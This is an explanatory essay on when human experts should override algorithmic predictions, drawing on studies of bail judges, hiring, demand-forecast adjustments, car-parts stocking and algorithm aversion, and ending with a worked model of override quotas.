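A quota limits how often experts override, so it matters whether those who override more also make worse overrides. In the hiring data, they seem to. Among the bail judges there was no such link, so a uniform cap would block about as many overrides by a judge who improves on the model as by one who does worse.

Reducing overrides doesn't reliably improve results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges who were up for re-election. The judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal soon afterwards, but defendants' misconduct rates changed little.

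A high override rate can even go with good results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomised field trial of risk scores in a criminal court. A judge received the defendant's scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, and decided without them in the rest. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and the court followed the recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations made no significant difference to the rate of errors. But Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that replacing the judge with the risk score would have led to worse decisions about cash bail. If the judge with the score did better than the score alone, the accounting rule for yes/no predictions implies that more of the overrides were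 right than wrong.

The trial doesn't necessarily contradict the larger bail study. The model in the trial recommended cash bail too readily, which raised its error count. Angelova and colleagues compare judges and the model at the same release rate, so neither is stricter than the other. Some of the judge's advantage in the trial may come from being more lenient than the model rather than from skill at picking exceptions.

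When people override a prediction because they have a different aim, they create what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. The problem is small in bail decisions, where the law allows only one aim, and much larger in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a prediction of whether an offender would commit another crime. The judges systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested other objectives, and the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. The clearest example, from a 2019 version of the paper, is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are especially likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so a judge can know the risk and still think that a 19-year-old deserves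 one.

Other aims are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race also predicted departures from the recommendations in Virginia, with longer sentences for Black offenders. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail in Kentucky, found that recommending leniency made judges 30 to 40 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation shields a judge from blame if the defendant later offends. If so, judges make some harsh decisions because they fear blame, and may not think the defendant is dangerous. The judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

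The studies differ on all three points:

| Study | How often experts overrode | Were the overrides right? | Room for another aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Angelova and colleagues | 18% of cases | Fewer than half, for about 90% of judges | Little, by law |
| Hiring, Hoffman and colleagues | 22% of possible exceptions | Worse hires where managers made more exceptions | Some, but no gain in output per hour |
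| Child protection, De-Arteaga and colleagues | 34% of mandatory flags | Unknown overall; more overrides where the flag was wrong | Considerable |
| Bail trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* | About 30% of recommendations | Probably more than half | Some |
| Sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac | Often | Hard to judge from reoffending alone | Considerable |

Researchers can sometimes tell a judge's mistakes from the judge's other aims without knowing exactly what the judge wants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study in which Ashesh Rambachan looked for bail decisions that a judge's preferences could not explain if the judge's predictions were accurate. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting a model decide only where judges make such mistakes gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Whether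 letting the model decide every case improved results depended on how much weight society gives to keeping people out of jail compared with preventing misconduct. The benefit of a quota also depends on how aims are weighted wherever experts have aims that the model leaves out, because a quota limits both their mistakes and their legitimate exceptions.

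## When do adjustments to sales forecasts and stock orders help?

Adjustments to sales forecasts are much easier to study than bail or hiring decisions because the outcomes are usually known. If a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650, the month's sales will show which number was closer, unless the product sells out. Firms keep thousands of these forecasts, so researchers can compare different kinds of adjustment.

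In most firms, software first predicts the demand for each product, often from past sales alone. Planners then review the forecasts, usually in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production, and change some of them. They may know about a promotion, a price rise or a strike that the software can't take into account. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a drug company that held 17 review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. At a retailer in the same study, four forecasters had to deal with more than 26,000 forecasts a week.

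### Scoring an adjustment

The value of an adjustment is the model's error minus the error that remains afterwards:

value of an adjustment = |model's forecast − actual sales| − |adjusted forecast − actual sales|

Forecasters call this forecast value added. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical forecasting system, keeps every version of a forecast so that a firm can calculate it.

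Fildes and Goodwin give an example in which the model forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and the firm sells 580. The model's error is 20 and the planner's is 70, so the adjustment has a value of −50. If the firm had sold 640, the errors would have been 40 and 10, and the same adjustment would have had a value of +30.

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, divide the adjustment by the change that was actually needed:

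β = (adjusted forecast − model's forecast) ÷ (actual sales − model's forecast)

The new error is |1 − β| times the old one, so an adjustment helps whenever β is between 0 and 2. If β is negative, the planner moved the forecast in the wrong direction and made it worse. If β is between 0 and 1, the planner moved it in the right direction but not far enough, which still improves it. If β is above 1, the planner went too far, but the forecast still improves unless the adjustment was at least twice as large as needed. In the example with sales of 640, the forecast needed 40 more units and the planner added 50, so β is 1.25 and the error falls to a quarter of what it was.

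### Large and small, up and down

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones.

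*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the four companies, reports that the three manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. The retailer changed 8 per cent in one group of products and 14 per cent in another. The table shows the manufacturers' results, with errors as percentages of actual sales.

| Manufacturers' adjustments | Downward | Upward |
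|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,392 | 4,013 |
| Average error, before → after | 46.9% → 26.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Median error, before → after | 20.7% → 15.7% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Right direction, smaller half of adjustments | 63% | 55% |
| Right direction, larger half of adjustments | 79% | 74% |
| Possible range of the hit rate | 47–72% | 34–66% |

The last row follows from the working paper's counts. Adjustments that are in the right direction but too small are always hits, and those in the wrong direction never are. The range runs from counting none of the overshoots as hits to counting all of them.

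Upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the average, because a few of them were extremely bad. The planners usually picked products whose forecasts needed raising, but they raised them too much. At the median, the model's forecasts for these products were 9.8 per cent too low, and the adjusted forecasts were 9.4 per cent too high. A quota would not correct this mistake, because it limits the number of adjustments and not their size.

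Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward adjustments would have raised this reduction to more than 20 points. The second figure seems to cover only the downward adjustments that would remain, so the two are not quite comparable. If the forecasts that would return to the model's number are included, the improvement is about 9 points, which is still more than twice the actual gain. The extra improvement comes entirely from preventing upward adjustments, which increased the error on average.

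At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. However, Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than how much would sell. If the model expected sales of 500, they might enter 550. Like the Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders, they had an aim that the model left out, so it is unfair to judge them by forecast error. But they had never worked out how much risk of running out of stock the firm should accept, and they called their numbers forecasts, which could mislead other managers.

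A poor model can also make planners look better than they are. At the retailer, a forecast that repeated the latest sales figure had a lower average error than the software or the planners. In some of their successful downward adjustments, the planners may therefore have corrected for bad software without using any special knowledge.

### Why planners tweak, and why they aim too high

A small adjustment can't help much, because it can't reduce the error by more than its own size. If the model is wrong by 100 units, a change of five leaves an error of at least 95. Planners still make many small changes, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect that some do it to show they are doing their job. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts at the top of the agenda, because people get tired and accept later ones with little scrutiny.

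Planners can also use small changes to hedge. A planner who has heard an unreliable rumour about a big order may raise the forecast a little. Planners tend to make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. This may be why large adjustments were more often in the right direction.

Banning small adjustments may not improve firms' forecasts. In the working paper, Fildes and colleagues tested what would happen if planners dropped the smaller half of their adjustments. The average error rose in three of the four groups and hardly changed in the fourth. Many of the small adjustments were cautious but in the right direction, and the most damaging mistakes were large. So the main benefit of giving up small adjustments is the time saved.

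More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin favour optimism as the explanation for the poor results of such adjustments. When planners estimate the effect of a promotion, they hear from sales and marketing colleagues who are enthusiastic about it. Fildes and Goodwin also checked whether planners had merely expected the extra sales too early, but found no evidence of this.

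Planners may also forecast too high on purpose. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, suggest that managers would rather predict too much than run out of stock. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, attribute overestimates to forecasters' failure to separate a sales forecast from a plan for meeting demand. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic ordering, store managers tended to inflate the recommended quantities. They also delayed recommended orders and rushed to place orders the system had not recommended.

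### The same pattern in later data

Data from other firms are less favourable to planners. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) studied experts in 35 countries who adjusted sales forecasts for pharmaceutical products. Their adjusted forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave too much weight to their own contribution.

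Some of these adjustments seem to come from habit. In *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009), the best predictor of an expert's next adjustment was the expert's previous adjustments, which had about three times the weight of the model's past errors. Adjustments would be harder to predict if experts were responding to new information about each product.

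Some adjustments may count the same information twice. A planner who sees that sales jumped last month may raise the forecast, even though the model has already taken the jump into account. Legerstee and colleagues cite a questionnaire in which managers said they used recent sales figures even though they knew the model did too. Half of those who replied did not rely on the model's forecast at all when making their own. Some changes recorded as adjustments may therefore be separate forecasts by people who ignored the model.

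The largest recent comparison is *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which combines about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond more to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

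The advantage of large downward adjustments appears in several firms and has lasted for almost two decades. The average benefit of adjusting is much less consistent and depends on the firm, its software and what its planners are predicting.

### Overrides at a car-parts retailer

Better forecasts are useful to a firm only if they lead to better decisions, but those decisions are hard to judge when some outcomes are missing. If a shop stops selling a product, nobody can see how many it would have sold. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha avoided this problem by running an experiment, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020).

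George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment that researchers ran with an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer had a tool that used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to pick out parts that shops should stop stocking. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept the parts. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others, which the researchers selected at random. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products.

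Profits were 5.77 per cent lower in the shops that followed the overrides. The overrides raised profits by more than 23 per cent on parts in their growth stage (new to the market), but most parts were mature or in decline, so the losses on these outweighed the gains.

New parts have little sales history for the tool to learn from, but buyers could also get information from their suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer knows which parts are failing before independent shops see any demand. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers often talked to their suppliers about these failures. For an old part, the sales history already contained most of what a supplier could tell them.

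Another study of a car-parts retailer shows how poorly managers may choose their overrides. Choi, Forker and colleagues, in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, report that managers overrode 48 per cent of a model's stocking recommendations in one product category. They probably shouldn't have done so in 38 per cent of all cases, which leaves about 10 per cent, or roughly one override in five, that were justified. In another 10 per cent of cases, the managers kept the model's recommendation when an override might have improved the decision. Overriding was therefore justified in about 20 per cent of all cases, so if the managers had picked cases at random, about the same share of their overrides would have been justified.

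Adjustments did better in a second experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele let merchants change a demand forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to decide on stock. Profits were 4.92 per cent higher than with automation alone. Adjustments may have done better here because the merchants changed only the forecast, not the stocking decision, but the two experiments may differ in other ways too.

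Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the *Web Appendix* to that paper, show when an adjustment makes forecasts less noisy:

variance of new error = variance of old error + variance of adjustments + 2 × covariance of old error and adjustments

Adjusting always adds the second term, so it helps only if the adjustments offset the model's errors strongly enough to make the third term negative and larger in size than the second. In this experiment, the second term added 2,361 to the variance and the third removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,769. But a merchant with real private information can still make forecasts worse if the rest of the adjustment is noise.

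When the researchers ranked all the products by the previous year's profit, the top fifth accounted for 97 per cent of the overall profit gain from adjustments. In three of the lower tenths, adjustments reduced profits. The merchants changed about 80 per cent of the forecasts for established products, so the firm could have greatly reduced the number of adjustments and kept nearly all of the benefit by letting merchants adjust only the most profitable products. This rule would not have required the merchants to judge which of their ideas were best.

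### Averaging the model and the manager

Another way to use what planners know is to combine their forecast with the model's. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination did best in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16 per cent, over the better of the two alone. They proposed giving the model and the manager equal weight.

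Averaging works best when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome. Suppose the model forecasts 600 units, a manager who hasn't seen the model's forecast predicts 700, and sales are 640. The model's error is 40 and the manager's is 60, but their average of 650 has an error of 10. If sales are 720, both forecasts are too low, so their errors don't cancel. The average then has an error of 70, which is better than the model's 120 but much worse than the manager's 20.

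The evidence for equal weights is fairly good but easy to overstate. *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* (2009) looked for the best mix of the model's and the local expert's forecasts in 37 countries, at 12 forecast horizons each. The best mix beat both forecasts in 89 per cent of these country-horizon pairs, and its weight was close to a half on average. But the researchers chose each weight after they knew the sales, and with hindsight some mix will nearly always beat both. The two forecasts fell on opposite sides of actual sales in only about 27 per cent of cases at short horizons.

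If the planner has already seen the model's forecast, averaging the two forecasts just halves the planner's adjustment. If the adjustment is β times the correction needed, halving it changes the error from |1 − β| to |1 − β/2| times the model's. Halving helps if the planner moved the forecast in the wrong direction or overshot the needed correction by more than a third, and otherwise it does harm. The results for upward and downward adjustments fit this pattern. In a sample of 3,096 upward adjustments by the manufacturers, Fildes and colleagues found that halving reduced the average error from 39.2 to 30.3 per cent, about the same as the model's own 30.6. When planners lowered a forecast, they often didn't lower it enough, and halving made this worse.

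Yes/no decisions, such as whether a shop stocks a part or a social worker makes a visit, can't be averaged. If the model and the expert both give probabilities, an organisation can average those before it decides, but averaging can cancel the best overrides. Suppose a formula gives a man a 99 per cent chance of going to the cinema, and a friend who has seen his broken leg puts it at 2 per cent. The average is 50.5 per cent, so the prediction is still that he will go.

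### Which cases reward an adjustment?

Adjustments are most likely to help when the planner knows about a specific event that the model doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike or a promotion. The information has to be reliable, and the planner has to judge the size of the effect, which planners often get wrong when they adjust upward. Adjustments are also more likely to help when the sales history is short, provided that the planner has another source of information, as the car-parts buyers did.

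Adjustments also seem to work better for forecasts further ahead. In a retail field experiment, *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) found that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011), adjusted forecasts were less accurate than the model's at every horizon, but the gap was smallest at distant horizons. Recent sales are probably a good guide to next week's, but a planner may know about company plans that could affect next year's.

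Researchers disagree about whether adjustments help when sales are unstable. Fildes and colleagues, in a working paper, agree with Revilla and colleagues that adjustments help more when sales are steady, but Choi and colleagues found that managers improved stocking decisions when demand was volatile. Both could be right, because sales can vary for reasons a manager could find out about or purely by chance. When the variation is due to chance, a manager can easily see a pattern that isn't there.

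A firm can use a product's age, its past profit and the forecast horizon to decide which forecasts planners should review, because it can look these up before anyone changes a number. It learns the size and direction of an adjustment only once a planner has proposed it, but these can help it decide which adjustments to check, starting with the large upward ones.

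## Why do people override in the wrong cases?

An expert who is good at recognising exceptions will still override too often if exceptions are rare. Suppose 20 cases in 1,000 are true exceptions, where the model is wrong because it leaves out a relevant fact. An expert notices 90 per cent of them but mistakes 10 per cent of the other 980 cases for exceptions. The expert therefore flags 18 true exceptions and 98 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged cases are true exceptions.

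A sharper eye for exceptions would hardly help. If the expert noticed all 20, the real share would rise to 17 per cent. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 27 per cent. For half of the flagged cases to be real, the expert could mistake at most 18 of the 980 ordinary cases for exceptions, or fewer than 2 per cent. The general formula is

share of flagged cases that are real = p·d ÷ [p·d + (1 − p)·f]

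where p is the share of all cases that are true exceptions, d is the share of those that the expert notices, and f is the share of ordinary cases that the expert wrongly flags. If 200 cases in 1,000 were exceptions, the same expert would flag 180 true ones and 80 false ones, and 69 per cent would be real. This may be part of the reason why the car-parts buyers' overrides made money on new parts, which the tool knew little about, and lost it on old ones.

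Some overrides in false exceptions are right by luck, because the model also makes mistakes in ordinary cases. If it is wrong in 10 per cent of ordinary cases and the false exceptions are unrelated to its mistakes, about 10 of the 98 false exceptions will lead to right overrides. The expert then makes 28 right overrides and 88 wrong ones, a hit rate of 24 per cent, and lowers accuracy by six percentage points.

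None of this explains why ordinary cases look exceptional in the first place. Experiments point to several reasons.

### Always meeting the model halfway

People who have their own estimate and can also see a model's often settle on a number in between. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting:

final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × model's prediction

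The mistake is to use the same weight, w, in every case, whether or not one has valuable private information. Suppose a planner always uses a weight of one half and the model forecasts sales of 600 units each month. In an ordinary month, the planner has only the sales history that the model uses, guesses 700 and enters 650, although there is no reason to change the forecast. The next month, the planner learns that a large customer has cancelled, rightly expects sales of 200 and enters 400, which is twice the right figure. The planner follows the model too little in the first month and too much in the second.

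Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

In one of two further experiments, showing people which facts the algorithm used reduced their error by 25 per cent. In the other, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34 per cent. Following that advice, the planner in the example would leave the first forecast at 600 and subtract the cancelled order from the second. So these participants could use what they knew better once they separated it from their general opinion of the product.

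Radiologists seem to have a similar difficulty. A working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also ignored the overlap between the two, so they could count the same shadow on a scan twice, much as planners do with a recent jump in sales. Economists call this correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a theory of when AI assistance helps or does harm.

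### Losing trust after a mistake

People may also turn against a model because of mistakes it made in other cases. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this. In the first, 361 people forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first saw the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, by themselves or by both, and a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

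The model was more accurate than people, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. The same happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but as a group they still chose it less often than people who hadn't seen its results.

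People may override in the wrong cases partly because they expect too much of the model. In one of the airline studies, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when about six was realistic. They were also too optimistic about human forecasters, but seeing a human's mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in the human.

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants whether people or models were better at different parts of forecasting. When the forecasts were about business students, participants thought people were better at detecting exceptions, even though the model used the same facts about each student. They saw no difference for the airline rankings. People may therefore expect exceptions just because the cases are human beings, even when the forecaster knows nothing the model doesn't.

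These participants chose one forecaster for the whole task, so the studies can't show which individual forecasts they would have overridden. But if trust falls after a visible mistake, people will probably override more in the cases that follow, whatever those cases are like. Similarly, the less skilled bail judges jailed more defendants after hearing about someone else's violent crime.

Not everyone distrusts models. Six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the 2015 studies, in which people had more confidence in the model than in human forecasters if they hadn't seen its results. But anyone who uses a model at work for long will see it fail.

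### Leaving the largest errors alone

People also miss cases in which they should override. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict the mathematics results of 20 American high-school students, a task taken from Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Each participant received recommendations from either a statistical model or another person, and the two sources were equally accurate. The researchers let 184 randomly chosen participants adjust the recommendations as they liked and required the other 108 to accept them.

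People who could adjust the recommendations did so 63 per cent of the time, and their predictions were slightly worse. They were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the recommendations.

The researchers then looked separately at the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth.

| Recommendations | Share that participants changed | Average size of a change |
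|---|---|---|
| Smaller errors | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |
| Largest errors | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |

Participants changed the worst recommendations slightly less often than the others, by four percentage points, and made smaller changes when they did. If they had been able to recognise bad recommendations, they would have changed far more of the worst ones.

The participants had little chance of recognising the cases where the model was wrong, because they saw only the facts that the model used. If a student did much better than her profile suggests, a person reading that profile will underestimate her, as the model did. Most participants were university students in Zurich, who probably knew little about American schools. By contrast, the call workers in Allegheny County could look up a family's true history, and they did override more often when the score was wrong. So the experiment shows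 how people behave when they have nothing to add, and even then they changed almost two-thirds of the recommendations.

A wrong recommendation can also influence how people judge a case. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. People who come to agree with a wrong recommendation have no reason to override it.

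### Explanations that change only the number of overrides

Showing people how a model reached its answer might help them tell when it is wrong. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography and got six wrong. All six mistakes matched a gender stereotype, as the AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

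One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The researchers had trained two models, one on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and one on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance". They chose biographies for which both models gave the same answer, so all the groups saw the same recommendations and only the explanations differed.

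Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw explanations with gendered words overrode 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw explanations with job-related words. They suspected bias and overrode more recommendations that fitted a stereotype, whether those recommendations were right or wrong. Neither type of explanation helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

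The extra overrides did little harm here because the AI was wrong so often that overrides picked at random would have been right 43 per cent of the time. With a model that was right in 95 per cent of cases, the same suspicion would have lowered accuracy much more.

Other research on explanations is mixed. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people judge when to rely on an AI, and in many studies have made their judgment worse. A few studies, however, found that people using an AI with explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues add that even when explanations improve accuracy, people may just be following a good AI more often. Similarly, a quota on overrides can improve results without making anyone better at choosing which cases to override.

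Balakrishnan and colleagues had more success with a list of the facts their algorithm used, probably because their participants had private information. Participants could check the list to see whether the prediction already included what they knew. The people who read the biographies had no extra knowledge to compare with the highlighted words.

### Little feedback on past overrides

Experts might correct some of these habits if they learned how their overrides turned out, but they often don't find out. Sele and Chugunova gave their participants no feedback because, in many real uses of algorithms, nobody knows straight away whether a prediction was correct. In bail decisions, the feedback is also one-sided because judges can learn only how the defendants they released behaved.

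Where outcomes are available, experts also need to see the model's original prediction. Even this may not be enough, because some participants in the 2015 studies saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result after every practice round, and many still preferred their own forecasts. But they saw the results one at a time, and a running total might have been harder to dismiss.

### Too little experience, or too much

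More experience should help people recognise a model's mistakes, but it may also make them less willing to accept its advice. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied both effects among 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. A new tool read each request for help and listed likely solutions from about 7,000 sets of instructions. The worker could choose a solution, which the software then carried out, or reject the whole list and leave the problem for someone to solve by hand. The tool's first suggestion was right about 90 per cent of the time, though the workers didn't know this.

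Most workers received four problems to solve by hand and nearly identical versions to solve with the tool. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Workers with up to three years' experience solved fewer problems with it than by hand, and those with ten years or more solved about as many either way.

Both the least and the most experienced workers often rejected correct advice, apparently for different reasons. The problems novices rejected took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer than the ones novices attempted, so novices were probably giving up on problems they didn't understand. Veterans rejected problems that were no harder than the ones they attempted. When workers attempted a problem with the tool, success rose with experience, which suggests veterans had the skill to use it well.

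In interviews, veteran workers said they understood how the company's systems were connected and would have to answer for any damage. One with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script". These workers expected to be blamed if following a recommendation caused damage, whereas bail judges in Kentucky seemed to treat a recommendation as protection from blame.

The explanation is less certain than the pattern because it rests on interviews and on comparisons between workers who differed in other ways. The experiment also lasted only four hours, so the veterans might have come to trust the tool later. But other experts have also resisted advice. Allen and Choudhury describe an experiment by Logg and colleagues in which national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, which made their forecasts less accurate.

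### What a quota could correct

A quota can reduce false alarms, but its effect on the hit rate depends on how the flagged cases look to the expert. If the 18 true exceptions seem clearer than the 98 false ones, an expert limited to 20 overrides can keep most of the true ones. If all 116 look equally convincing, the 20 overrides will include only about three true exceptions. The hit rate then stays at 24 per cent, and the quota blocks about 23 overrides that would have been right, including 15 true exceptions.

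A quota would also stop planners from averaging their opinion with every forecast, because they would have to leave most forecasts unchanged. But it wouldn't ensure that they correct a forecast fully when they need to. The planner who hears about the cancelled order could still use an override to enter 400 instead of 200.

Under a quota, people who have just seen a model fail couldn't abandon it altogether, but they might use up their overrides on the next few cases. People who suspect the model of bias might use theirs on answers that look biased, whether or not those answers are wrong.

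A limit on overrides cannot make people override when they see no reason to. Sele and Chugunova's participants left 40 per cent of the worst recommendations unchanged, and a limit would probably have increased that share. A limit also doesn't give novices the knowledge they lack or give experts feedback on their past overrides, although an organisation can review 20 overrides more easily than 116.

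## How could a quota raise accuracy, and how large should it be?

A quota is meant to make the expert compare possible overrides and use the few allowed where the evidence against the model is strongest. The organisation only has to count overrides, so it doesn't need to know what the expert knows or define an exception.

Published proposals for a quota justify it in different ways. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly wanted to get people to use a model at all, and suggested that people might accept one if they could "slightly or occasionally" alter its forecasts. They expected the changes to do some harm, and thought a limit would keep it small. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, propose a fixed number of overrides per decision episode so that workers filter their ideas and keep the most valuable. At a Chinese vending-machine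 company, they limited some workers to two downward changes in stock per machine, and report that these workers did choose better products to override.

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) starts from the view that overrides are often limited already. A caseworker in homelessness services can depart from the standard rule only so often, because housing places are scarce and managers are watching. The paper models this limit as a budget of K overrides over T periods. If cases arrive one at a time, the caseworker must also decide when to use an override.

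### Two hundred cases

Suppose a model is right in 160 of 200 cases, or 80 per cent. An expert who can override it freely changes 60 of its answers and ranks those changes by confidence before anyone knows the outcomes. Of the 10 overrides the expert is most confident about, 7 are right, as are 9 of the next 20 and 9 of the last 30. In total, 25 overrides are right and 35 are wrong, so the number of correct answers falls to 150, or 75 per cent.

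The expert has some skill. A hit rate of 42 per cent is about twice what random overrides would achieve, but it is below one half.

| Overrides allowed | Right | Wrong | Correct answers if the expert uses the top-ranked cases | Correct answers if a lottery picks from the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 164 (82%) | about 158 (79%) |
| 30 | 16 | 14 | 162 (81%) | 155 (77.5%) |
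| 60 | 25 | 35 | 150 (75%) | 150 (75%) |

A quota of 10 gives 14 more correct answers than free overriding. The last column shows the result if the organisation instead chose 10 of the 60 overrides by lottery. About 4 would be right and 6 wrong, leaving about 158 correct answers. So roughly 8 of the 14 extra correct answers come from damage limitation, which doesn't depend on the expert's choice, and the other 6 come from the selection effect.

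The same split works for any quota. Write F for the number of free overrides and f for their hit rate, and write k for the number under the quota and h for the hit rate then. The gain in correct answers over free overriding is

gain = (F − k)(1 − 2f) + 2k(h − f)

The first term, damage limitation, depends only on how many overrides the quota removes and how bad they were on average. The second term, the selection effect, is zero unless the hit rate changes. The terms are 8.3 and 5.7 for the quota of 10, and 5 and 7 for the quota of 30. The selection effect is larger with the quota of 30 because more overrides benefit from the better choice, but the total gain is smaller.

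Suppose an organisation introduces a quota of 10 and accuracy rises from 75 to 79 per cent. This doesn't show that its staff are using better judgement, because choosing the permitted overrides by lottery would have raised accuracy as much, and banning overrides would have raised it more. To tell whether staff are selecting better overrides, the organisation has to look at the hit rate, the share of overrides that are correct. Even a higher hit rate may not justify the quota, since a rise from 42 to 48 per cent would reflect better selection but still leave most overrides wrong.

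The example also assumes that the quota doesn't change the expert's behaviour. An expert with only 10 overrides might examine each possible override more carefully, which would raise the hit rate further. Or the expert might stop looking for exceptions, knowing that the quota will rule out most of them.

### Where to stop

To find the best size, consider the overrides one at a time, from the most confident down. Let rⱼ be the chance that the override ranked j is right. By the accounting rule for yes/no predictions, on average

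correct answers with a quota of k = model's correct answers + (2r₁ − 1) + (2r₂ − 1) + … + (2rₖ − 1)

Each term is positive only if rⱼ is above one half. If the expert's ranking is sound, rⱼ falls down the list, and the organisation should allow overrides until the next one would be right less than half the time.

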